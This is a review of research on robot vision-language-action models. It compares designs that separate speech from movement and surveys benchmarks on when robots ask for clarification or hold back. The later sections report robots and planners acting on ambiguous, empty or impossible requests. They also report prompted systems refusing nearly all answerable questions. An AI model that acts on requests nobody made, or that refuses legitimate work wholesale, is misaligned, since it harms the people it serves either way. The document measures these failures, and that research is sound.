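A network that writes one token at a time can produce a word or a movement at each step, but not both, so OneTwoVLA's arm may have to wait while the model writes. People who want separate machinery think a robot should be able to talk while it moves, just as a person can answer a question while carrying a bowl to the microwave. They also argue that speech and movement interfere with each other in training, so that a model gets worse at one as it learns the other.

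The two arguments support different kinds of separation. A robot that talks while moving needs two outputs that can run at the same time. Protecting its language ability from robot training requires keeping some weights unchanged during that training. Neither argument shows that one part of the robot should decide when to speak and another how to move.

### What robot training does to language

In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways that robot training harms a vision-language model. The first is forgetting, in which robot data overwrite the links between pictures and words that the model learned earlier. The second is interference, in which control and understanding degrade each other when trained together. To counter forgetting, they teach control first and then gradually reintroduce image-and-text data. They address interference with a mixture of experts, in which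 a fixed rule switches part of the network between one set of weights for control and another for conversation.

*CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several models on MMMU and MMStar, two benchmarks of questions about images. CollabVLA builds on the vision-language model InternVL2.5, the only model below without robot training.

| Model | Parameters | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
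| InternVL2.5 | 4 billion | 51.8 | 58.7 |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ECoT, which writes out its reasoning before it moves | 7 billion | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ChatVLA | 2 billion | 37.4 | 47.2 |
| CollabVLA with one shared adapter | 4 billion | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| CollabVLA with two adapters | 4 billion | 49.0 | 57.2 |

ChatVLA's language ability did not seem to make it worse at movement, since Zhou and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier VLAs such as OpenVLA on 25 real-robot manipulation tasks.

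OpenVLA's zero scores are evidence of forgetting, because its robot training taught it only to output movements. To prevent this, Brohan and colleagues kept questions about images in RT-2's training. Forgetting is therefore a reason to use better training data, which a single network could also have.

Comparing two versions of CollabVLA provides more evidence about interference. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original network frozen. When one adapter had to serve both movement and language, the model did much worse at both. It succeeded in 28.5% of simulated tasks that involved moving one object near another, compared with 51.0% for a version with two adapters. The comparison is fair because neither version could ask questions.

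Part of this drop may again be forgetting. CollabVLA's training covers movement first and language second, and the objective for the second stage has no term for movement. A shared adapter could get worse at movement simply because the second stage didn't train it on movement. Forgetting wouldn't explain why its language was also worse, since language came last. Interference is a plausible explanation, but a single adapter also has fewer trainable weights than two, which could have the same effect.

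Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, more directly compared using one network with using two. Their system, ELLSA, joins a speech expert built from the language model Llama 3.1 to an action expert built from a trained robot model. They also trained each starting model alone on both speech and action. The table gives accuracy on two sets of spoken questions and average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

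| Model | Llama Questions | TriviaQA | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, starting from the speech model | 62.7% | 29.7% | 2% |
| One network, starting from the robot model | 32.7% | 9.1% | 70% |
| ELLSA, both experts joined | 74.7% | 45.2% | 89% |
| Each expert alone, on its own job | 77.7% | 55.9% | 95% |

The joined experts did much better, but they also started with an advantage. ELLSA began with one network already trained on language and another already trained on movement, while each single network had to learn the other job almost from scratch on fairly little data. A single network trained on both kinds of data from the beginning might do much better. The bottom row also shows that combining the two jobs lowered performance even with separate weights. Wang and colleagues calculated the drop as about 10% for speech and about 6% for robot performance.

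In *VLASCD*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict arises at the output, because jobs that share one output channel exclude each other and training favours one at the expense of the rest. Their alternative produces dialogue and driving decisions in parallel. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it substantially outperformed language models, VLAs and reinforcement-learning models when it had to chat and drive at once. Those systems differ from it in more than their output channels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the channel's effect. The system is also a single model trained under one framework, so the results support parallel outputs more than separate models.

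### CollabVLA: a separate head for asking

CollabVLA divides the work more finely than the other designs. Its backbone, InternVL2.5, stays frozen throughout training and carries two adapters, one for control and one for reflection, meaning short written comments on the scene and on what has gone wrong. Within each layer, a small gate sets how much each adapter contributes. Leaving out some fixed scaling factors, the output is

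$$h = W_0 x + g_c\,\Delta_c x + g_r\,\Delta_r x, \qquad g_c + g_r = 1$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ the frozen weights, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ the control and reflection adapters, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ the gate's weights. While the robot carries a bowl across an empty counter, the gate might give control 0.9 and reflection 0.1 (invented figures). When a second bowl turns up, the balance should shift towards reflection.

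In each round, the model writes a reflection, and a small classifier called the ask head uses it to decide whether to consult the person. If so, the robot shows the person the reflection, adds the reply to its goal and runs the model again. If not, the reflection and a set of internal action signals go to a movement generator, which works much like π0's action expert.

Training has two stages. In the first, the control adapter and the movement generator learn from robot recordings with short written plans. In the second, the movement generator stays frozen while both adapters learn to write reflections and the ask head learns from examples labelled "ask" or "don't ask". Sun and colleagues made many of the difficult examples by adding a similar object to a scene, shuffling the images or altering the recorded actions. Errors in asking update only the ask head, so learning when to ask can't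 disturb the language or the movement.

The simulated tests covered 200 tasks of eight types, and CollabVLA had the highest success rate on every type. Removing its ability to ask questions lowered success from 58.5% to 50.8% on picking up objects, from 62.2% to 51.0% on moving one object near another, and from 63.8% to 55.5% on drawers. It asked an average of 1.9 questions per successful task. Asking questions increased its time slightly, from 32 to 36 on a relative scale from 5 to 95.

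A language model played the human in these tests, using a hidden script that specified the surroundings, the objects and the goal. It was always available and had the answer. The gain of roughly eight to eleven percentage points is therefore close to the most that asking could achieve with this robot. Asking would help less if the person were in the next room or hadn't decided which bowl they wanted.

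Sun and colleagues also added ask heads to other robot models and trained them on their own data. On the task of moving objects, π0 with an ask head succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for CollabVLA, though it asked nearly twice as many questions. The gap was just as small on two real robot arms, which were tested on five families of task, each with four versions of increasing difficulty. CollabVLA completed an average of 2.5 of the four versions, and π0 with an ask head completed 2.3. OpenVLA with an ask head completed only 0.9, and in simulation it asked far too often, at 7.2 questions per successful task. A good movement generator and the opportunity to ask seem to matter more than CollabVLA's particular arrangement of experts.

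### VITA-E: two copies of one model

CollabVLA still alternates between speaking and moving, because it reflects and then either asks or moves. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) instead runs two copies of the same VLA side by side. The active copy carries out the current task while the standby copy listens. If someone asks a question while the robot is moving, the standby copy answers and the active one continues the task. If someone gives a new task, the standby copy interrupts the active one and takes over.

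The language part of each copy controls the system by starting its output with a special marker. One marker introduces a reply that is only spoken, and another introduces an action. In an action reply, the text before a dividing marker goes to the loudspeaker, and the text after it goes to the movement generator as an instruction. For example, the robot might say "Okay, I'll put the toy away" while the movement generator receives "pick up toy and place in box". Other markers halt the robot or declare the task finished.

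The original vision-language model had no such vocabulary. Liu and colleagues made training examples by inserting remarks such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements and pairing them with the halt marker. This training raised the model's rate of correct responses to emergency stops from 0% to 100%, and the share of instructions it turned into valid actions from under 10% to 95%. The trained model recognised that a task was complete only 60% of the time, so this robot may finish a job without reporting it.

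The interactive tests used a humanoid robot, with 30 trials of each kind.

| Event during speech or movement | Success |
|---|---|
| A person interrupts the robot's speech | 100% |
| A person orders an emergency stop | 100% |
| A person switches the robot to another task | 93.3% |

In ten tests, spoken replies took an average of 2.26 seconds to arrive. Liu and colleagues saw the robot answer questions without pausing or moving less smoothly, but they did not measure this. The emergency stop worked 30 times in a row, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The stop also depends on the language model recognising the command.

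Both failures at switching tasks happened because the model misclassified a new order as conversation, so it replied politely and continued the old task. The second copy didn't cause them. Running two copies lets the robot talk and move at the same time, but the robot still has to decide whether a remark calls for words, a movement or both, and here a single language model makes that decision.

Two copies need more computing power than one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the language part frozen while the robot learned to move may also have hurt performance. On LIBERO, VITA-E did worse than GR00T, a robot model with a similar movement generator, particularly on tasks that depended on spatial relationships. GR00T's developers had adjusted its vision components during robot training, but they had also used far more robot data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

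### ELLSA: words and movement in every second

ELLSA gets both outputs from one continuous sequence, which it divides into blocks of one second. In each block, the model takes in a second of sound and the current camera images, writes eight tokens of text or a single token for silence, and then writes the tokens for a second of movement. If $h_k$ stands for everything up to and including the sound and images of second $k$, $w_k$ for the words and $a_k$ for the movement, then

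$$P(w_k, a_k \mid h_k) = P(w_k \mid h_k)\,P(a_k \mid w_k, h_k)$$

Every second, the robot can talk, move, do both or do neither, because the speech output can be silence and the movement output can be a placeholder that keeps the arm still. The speech and action experts have separate weights, but each can attend to everything in the shared sequence. The words come first in each block, so they can influence the movement that follows.

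Speaking while moving is useful for answers and narration, but to ask a clarification question the robot needs to speak and keep still. ELLSA was trained to answer questions, reject impossible instructions and stop on command, but not to ask which of two objects a person meant. The format allows a robot to ask about the bowls and wait, though nobody has shown that ELLSA would do so.

In simulation, Wang and colleagues played the robot a general-knowledge question while it was working, and it always began to answer within a second of the question ending. When no one spoke, it always stayed quiet and kept working. In 400 trials with a command such as "pause here", it said "Action Cancelled" and stopped 94.3% of the time. The commands were drawn from ten phrases, all of which it had heard in training in other synthetic voices.

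Questions about the task itself are more relevant to a robot that has to keep someone informed. For example, while ELLSA was putting a black bowl in a drawer, a synthetic voice asked where the bowl was. The right answer changed from on the table to in the gripper to inside the drawer as the task progressed. ELLSA answered 82.5% of such questions correctly, though there were only 12 questions, each with two or three possible answers, and the model had trained on questions of this kind. Even so, the speech expert had no training on images before the two experts were joined, so it must have got the information it needed about the scene through the shared attention.

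ELLSA got worse at both speech and movement when it did them at the same time. On LIBERO's longest tasks, its success rate fell from 84.4% to 73.2% when it also had to answer questions, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.2% to 35.1%. Its movement on shorter tasks was barely affected. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger speech encoder, which converts sound into a form the model can use, the relative loss shrank from 13.3% to 2.9% on the long tasks and from 22.3% to 13.5% on TriviaQA. They conclude that the loss comes mainly from limited capacity rather than from the design. That explanation fits the movement result better than the trivia result.

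The length of the block limits how quickly the robot can react. On a data-centre graphics card, ELLSA takes 0.79 seconds to go from sound to movement and 0.85 seconds to go from sound to speech. If a person finishes saying "stop" just after a block begins, the model can't start computing until the rest of the one-second block has passed, so by these figures the arm could keep moving for up to about 1.8 seconds. Blocks of 0.48 seconds reduce the computing time to 0.43 seconds for movement and 0.46 seconds for speech, but they lower success on the long tasks from 84.4% to 71.6%, probably because shorter chunks of movement fit together less well.

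ELLSA hasn't controlled a real robot. Its developers also didn't test whether people want a robot that chats while it works. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume people do because people chat while they work.

### XBot-Omni: movement that accompanies speech

A robot's gestures have to fit closely with its speech, since pointing at a bowl is useful only if the robot points while it says "this one". *XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker AGIBOT, describes a system that divides the work among three parts. A thinker interprets text, images, sound and video and composes a reply. A talker turns the reply into speech, and an actor generates gestures and facial expressions but doesn't pick up or carry things.

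The actor learns while the thinker and talker stay frozen, so its training can't damage the robot's language. It uses their internal signals directly, without waiting for the finished audio. To time a gesture, the system estimates when the robot will say the relevant word, $\hat T$, and subtracts the time $d$ that this kind of gesture needs for preparation:

$$T_{\text{start}} = \max(T_{\text{next}},\; \hat T - d)$$

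Here $T_{\text{next}}$ is the earliest time the actor can begin something new. If the robot will say "there" two seconds into its reply and pointing takes 0.4 seconds to prepare (invented figures), the arm starts to rise at 1.6 seconds.

The median delay before the robot's first motion was 527 milliseconds. When the actor received an object's position, training on pointing raised its spatial accuracy from 0.36 to 0.99, on a scale where recorded people scored almost 1. Its timing score reached 0.85, compared with 0.99 for people. Other gestures were less reliable. In 119 short replies that called for a particular gesture, such as indicating "left" or "large", a vision-language model given silent video recognised 54 clear and suitable gestures that had usable timing data, and the robot made 46 of those at the right moment.

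XBot-Omni supports separate generators for speech and movement, since neither has to wait for the other. It also shows how much the two need to share. Gu and colleagues object to the common method of generating gestures from audio alone, because the audio may not indicate what the robot meant or which object it was talking about. If the actor had only the sound of "the apple is right there", it could not determine where to point.

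### The reply from unified models

The usual objection to separate machinery is that each part may not account for what the others can do. Lin and colleagues raised this objection about planners in general, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for it in *RoboOmni*. When they paired a general model as planner with separately trained VLAs, the planner issued commands that the VLAs couldn't carry out. It also lost information about who was speaking, which matters if a child and an adult want different things.

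RoboOmni is a unified model, despite having parts called thinker, talker and executor. One backbone generates both words and movements, and its developers added 2,048 action tokens to its vocabulary. It learns both by predicting the next token. The talker and executor only convert the results into sound and motor commands. RoboOmni is probably the closest match so far to the three conditions for speech as an ordinary action, because the same network can generate either a word or a movement next and learns both in the same way.

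The robot has to work out what people want without a direct order, from cues such as a complaint that a juice is too sour or a doorbell during a conversation. It then checks its guess aloud. When a person only mentioned egg dumplings, the robot asked, "Would you like me to put the egg dumpling into the hot pot?" and waited for confirmation before it moved. Wang and colleagues show this behaviour in selected examples on a real arm, but they don't count how often the robot checked or how often it bothered people with a needless question.

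RoboOmni trained on existing robot recordings whose instructions GPT-4o had rewritten as household dialogues, voiced with more than 5,000 synthetic voices. In simulation, it succeeded on 85.6% of tasks with indirect requests of this kind. NORA, a VLA that received the dialogue as a transcript, was the best comparison model and averaged about 34% over the four groups of tasks (the paper's summary row gives 25.9%).

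Much of this huge margin probably comes from training. RoboOmni had been trained on this style of dialogue, while the comparison models had been built for short, explicit commands. When ten volunteers gave direct spoken instructions, RoboOmni succeeded 76.6% of the time and π0, working from transcripts, succeeded 73.8% of the time. π0 did better on the longest tasks. The planner in the paired systems hadn't been trained with its controllers either, so its unusable commands don't show that a planner and a controller trained together would fail in the same way. Hi Robot's trained planner is some evidence that they wouldn't.

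RoboOmni, which uses the unified design, needed about half as much time per step as systems that transcribed speech and then passed the text to a VLA, because transcription took up most of their time. ELLSA has separate experts but gains the same advantage by processing sound directly, so this is an argument against transcription more than against separate experts.

### Separate outputs or separate decisions

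The planner produces the words in Hansen and Xu's system from Google and in Hi Robot from Physical Intelligence. The systems in the table below share more machinery between speech and movement, but the decision to speak also tends to come from the part that interprets the scene.

| System | What speech and movement share | What is separate | What settles whether the robot speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
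| CollabVLA, Sun and colleagues | A frozen backbone | Two adapters, the ask head and the movement generator | The ask head, from the model's own reflection |
| VITA-E, Liu and colleagues | One trained model, in two copies | The running copies and the movement generator | The first marker that the language part writes |
| ELLSA, Wang and colleagues | Attention over one sequence | The weights of the two experts | The speech expert, by writing words or silence |
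| XBot-Omni, Gu and colleagues | The thinker's interpretation and reply | The talker and the actor | The thinker |
| RoboOmni, Wang and colleagues | The backbone, vocabulary and training objective | Only the final decoders | The backbone, by writing words or movements |

The evidence favours separate outputs for speech and movement. VITA-E and ELLSA can answer a question during a movement, which is difficult with a single stream of tokens. The evidence also favours giving speech and movement some weights of their own, although none of the comparisons fully separates the effect of interference from the effects of forgetting or a head start in training.

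A separate component for deciding when to ask has much less support. Only CollabVLA has one, and it works from a reflection that the shared backbone has written. Removing the component showed that asking helps, but Sun and colleagues did not compare it, on the same data, with letting the language part write a question when one is needed. Their results therefore don't show that a separate component is better.

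Keeping the decisions together also has a practical advantage when speech affects what the arm should do. When a robot asks which bowl to heat, for example, the arm should stop reaching for one of them until the person replies. A part that chose to ask but couldn't control the arm would repeat Hi Robot's problem of asking a question while carrying out a guess. Two independent parts could handle talking and moving when the robot answers "where is the bowl?", because the answer doesn't affect what the arm should do.

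A separate ask head has one advantage for people who prefer a calibrated rule, because it produces a single score for "ask". Developers could compare that score with a threshold set on labelled examples, as KnowNo does with its options. Sun and colleagues name a better-calibrated trigger as future work. A robot with a separate ask head could still use one shared interpretation of the scene for both words and movement, with a measured threshold to decide between them.

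## Whether robots ask or hold back when they should

The three views of the design lead to different expectations about when a robot will ask. If one model both interprets the scene and chooses between speaking and moving, it should ask when it finds two bowls that fit the request. People who want a calibrated rule expect such a model to guess confidently. Those who want separate machinery expect training on movement to have damaged the model's ability to ask.

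A robot can misjudge whether to ask or hold back in three ways. It can act on an unclear request, such as "the bowl" when there are two. It can act on a request that is impossible or that nobody made, for example by moving when the speech recogniser has produced an empty string. It can also ask a question or freeze when the request was clear and feasible.

### What a success rate leaves out

A missed question is one that the robot should have asked but didn't. A needless question is one that it asked although it already had enough information to choose well. Each needs its own rate:

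$$\text{missed} = \frac{\text{unclear requests on which the robot did not ask}}{\text{all unclear requests}} \qquad \text{needless} = \frac{\text{clear requests on which it asked}}{\text{all clear requests}}$$

The same pair of rates works for holding still, with impossible requests in place of unclear ones.

A robot's success rate doesn't show whether it asks when it should. Suppose a robot gets 100 requests, of which 80 are clear and 20 fit two bowls equally well. If it never asks, carries out the 80 clear requests and guesses right on half of the others, it succeeds 90% of the time. A second robot that asks about all 20 unclear requests but freezes on ten of the clear ones also succeeds 90% of the time. A third robot that asks about every request could score 100%, but few people would tolerate the 80 unnecessary questions for long.

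Success rates don't show whether a robot responds well to an impossible request. A robot told to fetch something that isn't there scores zero whether it stays still or turns on the stove.

### Planners that guess

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models as robot planners on 6,069 requests, each paired with a photograph of a real scene. The right response was always to decline or ask for clarification. Some requests named an object that wasn't in the scene, such as a rubber duck. Others could refer to several objects, depended on the person's taste ("my favorite drink"), contradicted themselves or required a sense the robot lacked, such as smell.

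The test draws on 1,250 images from five robotics datasets. A vision-language model listed the objects in each image, fixed rules searched the lists for problems, and templates turned the problems into requests. Another model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Abstained, all requests | Abstained, object missing | Abstained, several objects match |
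|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

The models did worst on the two-bowl problem. GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 420 requests that fitted several objects. Its most common mistake across the whole test was to pick one plausible target and carry on (964 cases), and in another 430 cases it made up a target that wasn't in the picture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained 14.2% of the time with reasoning switched off and 9.8% at the highest setting, perhaps because reasoning gives a model more chances to invent a workaround.

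Some of the guesses may be reasonable. One template produces "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls, and if the bowls are interchangeable, many people would rather the robot just took one. Guessing is harder to excuse when a request depends on taste, such as a request for somebody's favourite drink, but GPT-5.4 usually guessed on those requests instead of asking.

The prompt also pushed the models towards acting, with instructions to be "action-oriented" and to describe what they would do to complete the task. It did not mention asking or declining. Yeke and colleagues then tried a prompt that allowed abstention and listed the situations that call for it. On a subset of 1,000 requests, the abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

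This is a large change for a few lines of text, but the list in the prompt closely matched the categories in the test, and a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results show that the new prompt greatly reduced missed questions, but they don't measure how many needless questions it caused.

### Caution without better judgement

Prompting looks less promising in a test with both kinds of request. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, studied robots that answer questions about a home, either from recorded video or after exploring it. They first had 50 people watch videos of homes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked information the robot would need to answer them.

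Annotators then wrote 1,636 questions that a robot should decline, and the researchers paired them with 1,636 answerable ones. "What is on the white cabinet?", for example, has no single answer in a home with several white cabinets. People correctly declined 91.2% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%, GPT-5 declined 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.0%. When a question fitted several objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 4.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% for people. Models in both tests therefore had trouble when the words fitted more than one object, as with the two bowls, although the tasks were different. Neither test included newer planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, which may do better.

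Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models when to abstain. They report recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, and precision, which is the share of its refusals that were correct. Because the two sets of questions are the same size, these figures also give the rate of needless refusals:

$$\text{needless} = \text{recall} \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

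Without a special prompt, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters declined unanswerable questions with a recall of 28.6% and a precision of 76.9%. Given 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, it would correctly decline about 29. Those 29 would be 77% of its refusals, so it would also decline about nine answerable questions. The table applies the formula to this model and to an agent that explores the home before answering.

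| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with a general prompt | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with a detailed prompt | 62% | 41% |
| Exploring agent | 27% | 21% |
| Exploring agent with a general prompt | 82% | 65% |
| Exploring agent with a detailed prompt | 99% | 100% |

The prompts made both systems more cautious but barely better at telling the two kinds of question apart. With the detailed prompt, the exploring agent declined almost everything. The larger planners that Yeke and colleagues tested may make the distinction better, but their benchmark contains no clear requests, so it can't test this.

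Fine-tuning on examples taught Qwen2.5-VL that certain words, such as "who" and "design", tended to appear in questions it should decline. The trained model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and only about 10% of the answerable ones, but it did almost as well when the researchers randomised the images or removed them. A small classifier that read only the text of the question did nearly as well too. Word cues won't help with "put the bowl in the microwave", because whether that instruction is clear depends on how many bowls are on the counter.

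Wu and colleagues also tested a different exploring system, 3D-Mem, and found that unanswerable questions can disrupt a robot's search before it gives any answer. With clear questions, 3D-Mem reached the right place 77% of the time and processed an average of 36 camera frames. When it should have declined the question, its success rate at reaching the right place fell to 61% and the average rose to 51 frames. Some routes became longer, and others stopped too early.

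### Policies that always start

Planners can write a question, but most VLAs can only move or stay still, so they should at least stay still when given a bad instruction. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often six VLAs did this. They used a simulated kitchen that allowed ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. They ran each policy from the same 200 starting states and changed only the instruction. They counted the robot as holding still if its gripper stayed within 5 cm of where it began, touched nothing and completed no task.

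With an empty instruction, none of the six policies held still in any of the 200 episodes. π0.5, a successor to π0, completed one of the ten tasks 94% of the time, and four others did so 30.5% to 63% of the time. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed anything, but its gripper went to the stove in 198 episodes. None of the policies held still when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx" either.

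Impossible instructions had a similar effect. Jang and colleagues gave commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red" to two versions of GR00T. Neither version held still in any episode. One completed some other task 61% of the time, and the other did so 73% of the time.

The standard success rate can hide how often a robot acts without being told to. Each starting state belongs to one of ten tasks, and the standard score counts only that task. With an empty instruction, one version of GR00T scored 6.5%, which suggests that it hardly did anything, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of the same 200 episodes.

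The likely cause is the training data. Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has carried it out, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm is still. The data therefore contains no examples in which staying still is the right response.

#### Three attempts to make them wait

Jang and colleagues first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. The added sentence didn't make any of the six policies hold still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description.

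The second attempt was a gate outside the policy. Before the robot moves, the gate obtains one action chunk for the instruction $\ell$ and another for an empty instruction $\varnothing$, and compares them:

$$\text{hold still if} \quad d\big(A(\ell),\, A(\varnothing)\big) \le \tau$$

$d$ is the average difference between the two chunks. The threshold $\tau$ is set so that 95% of the differences caused by random noise alone fall below it. For one version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The typical difference was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a real instruction, so the gate could easily separate them.

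On five of the six policies, the gate held the robot still in at least 96% of episodes with empty or meaningless instructions, and it wrongly froze the robot on no more than 5% of real ones. It worked much worse on π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and froze the robot on 22% of ordinary instructions. Developers would therefore have to check a gate like this on each policy, for both needless freezing and missed stops. The gate also tests only whether the instruction changes the movement, not whether the robot can or should carry it out.

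For the third attempt, the researchers fine-tuned GR00T three times, with different random seeds, on data in which about 15% of the instructions were blank or meaningless and the correct response was to stay still. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, but their arms still tended to drift, and one policy held still in only 1% of the episodes with one type of input. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, none of the three ever held still, and they completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

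This resembles the result for Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned model. In both cases, the network learned to recognize the wording of bad requests but not to check requests against the scene. The VLA results come from one simulated kitchen and from policies tuned to that set of tasks, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Information that doesn't affect the choice

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. With the normal instruction, it succeeded 86.7% of the time. The word "not" clearly didn't stop the robot, though the difference of three trials could be chance.

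The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. In the later layers of all five VLAs they studied, a probe could identify the type of prompt, such as a correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one or one that named the wrong object, with over 99% accuracy. So the networks' internal activity distinguished "do" from "do not", but this had no visible effect on the arm's movements.

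The probe's accuracy shows that the information reached the network. It doesn't show that the network represented what the person wanted, because the probe may have relied on little more than the presence of the word "don't".

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same gap for objects. After the instruction changed, the policies contained recoverable information about the new target but often still went for the original one. Their attention stayed on the original object, and the instruction had only a weak effect on their movement. Jang and colleagues report that four policies in that study went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

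VLAs do use language in some settings. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T versions the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies carried it out 92% and 96% of the time. The difference from the earlier failures probably comes from what each policy needed during training. In that kitchen, all ten tasks share one layout, so only the words indicate which task to do. In the set of tasks where policies kept going for the old object, the layout already indicates the task, so a policy can do well in training without using the object's name.

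Grant and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time when the task could be identified from the layout, but only 5.8% of the time in the shared kitchen. In four of the five VLAs, they could also restore the choice of goal without an instruction by editing the activity at the positions where the instruction would normally be. Language can therefore control movement in these networks, but training had apparently not connected "do not" with staying still.

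For speech, this means that a network could represent that two bowls fit the request, yet the robot might never ask about them if nothing in training linked that information to the choice between asking and reaching. This is an inference, because the VLAs in these studies could not speak and the probes looked for types of prompt rather than ambiguity. But it suggests why putting the knowledge and the decision in one network, as OneTwoVLA does, doesn't ensure that the robot will ask.

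### Ask-to-Clarify: training a robot to ask first

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, trained a robot on this connection. Their planner is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and a separate network generates the movements. The planner's vocabulary has four extra tokens. One marks the request as ambiguous, one marks it as resolved, one allows the arm to move and one refuses the task. Software called the disambiguation gate reads these tokens and switches the robot between talking and moving.

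Suppose someone says "put the fruit on the plate" when there is an apple, a peach and an orange on the table. The planner should write the token for "ambiguous" and then a question. The gate suspends movement until the person answers. The planner then runs again with the whole conversation, and this continues until it can write a refined instruction:

$$I_{\text{refined}} = f(I_{\text{initial}},\, O,\, H)$$

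where $I_{\text{initial}}$ is the original request, $O$ the robot's observation and $H$ the questions and answers so far. If the refined instruction is "put the apple on the plate", the planner checks whether there is an apple and then either releases the arm or refuses. In Hi Robot, by contrast, the arm could keep moving during a question.

The planner first learns from 1,150 synthetic conversations, each with an ambiguous request, one to three rounds of questions and answers, and a resolved instruction. The developers then freeze the planner and train the movement network, along with a small adapter that connects the two, on 410 recorded demonstrations. When they let the planner keep learning during this training, it lost its ability to ask, and the robot failed completely at placing fruit on a plate. With the planner frozen, the robot succeeded 93% of the time. This supports the claim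 that training on movement can erase what a model has learned about conversation, at least when the movement training contains no conversation.

#### What the robot achieved

The tests used a real robot arm on 11 tasks, with 20 trials each. The robot had to place fruit, pour from a cup of a particular colour, stack blocks in the right order or drop a cube through a slot.

| System | Instruction it received | Success |
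|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous, could ask | 82.7% |
| Planner with 72 billion parameters, directing π0 | Ambiguous, could ask | 78.2% |
| Planner with 72 billion parameters, directing scripted movements | Ambiguous, could ask | 8.6% |
| π0 | Correct | 79.1% |
| π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens | Correct | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA | Correct | 20.5% |

The policies that couldn't ask received the correct instruction from the start. The comparison with π0 therefore shows that a robot that had to find out what the person wanted did about as well as one that was told. The gap of eight successes in 220 trials could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't measure how much asking helps when the instruction is ambiguous. In that case, a policy that picked one of three fruits at random would choose correctly only a third of the time, and handling mistakes would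 lower its success rate further.

The trained planner matched a model 36 times its size at identifying the right target, even though the larger model was prompted to look for ambiguity and ask. Without that prompt, models of all sizes did poorly. The trained planner also consistently refused when the requested object wasn't there. The refusals are good evidence that it used the picture, because the same instruction can be feasible in one scene and impossible in another.

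Lin and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked needless questions. Its success rate was almost unchanged when they gave it the correct instruction, but a robot that asked "do you mean the apple?" every time could achieve the same rate.

It is also unclear whether the robot would ask about unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity. Its training conversations covered the same four types of task as the tests, and the uncertainty was always about which fruit, which colour or which order. Lin and colleagues also tested the robot in dim light and with a pomegranate that looked like an apple, and it succeeded in 80% of trials in both cases. In dim light, the success rate of the large planner with π0 fell from 92.5% to 22.5%. These results are about vision and don't show what the robot would do if someone asked for "the usual breakfast" or said "put it away" when three cupboards were open. OneTwoVLA's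 question about two plates of meat remains better evidence that a trained robot can ask in a situation outside its robot data.

In these tasks, "the fruit" is always ambiguous and "the apple" is always clear, so the planner could learn when to ask from the wording alone, as Wu and colleagues' model did. An easy test would be to put a single apple on the table and ask for "the fruit". A robot that understood the scene would pick up the apple without asking.

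### Whether the failures count against speech as an action

The VLAs that moved when given empty, impossible or negated instructions could not speak, and their training had no examples of waiting. Their failures are a serious problem for anyone who deploys them, but they are weak evidence about how a network that can choose between asking and moving would behave. They do suggest that restraint has to be trained or enforced from outside the model, since instructing the VLAs to hold back had no useful effect.

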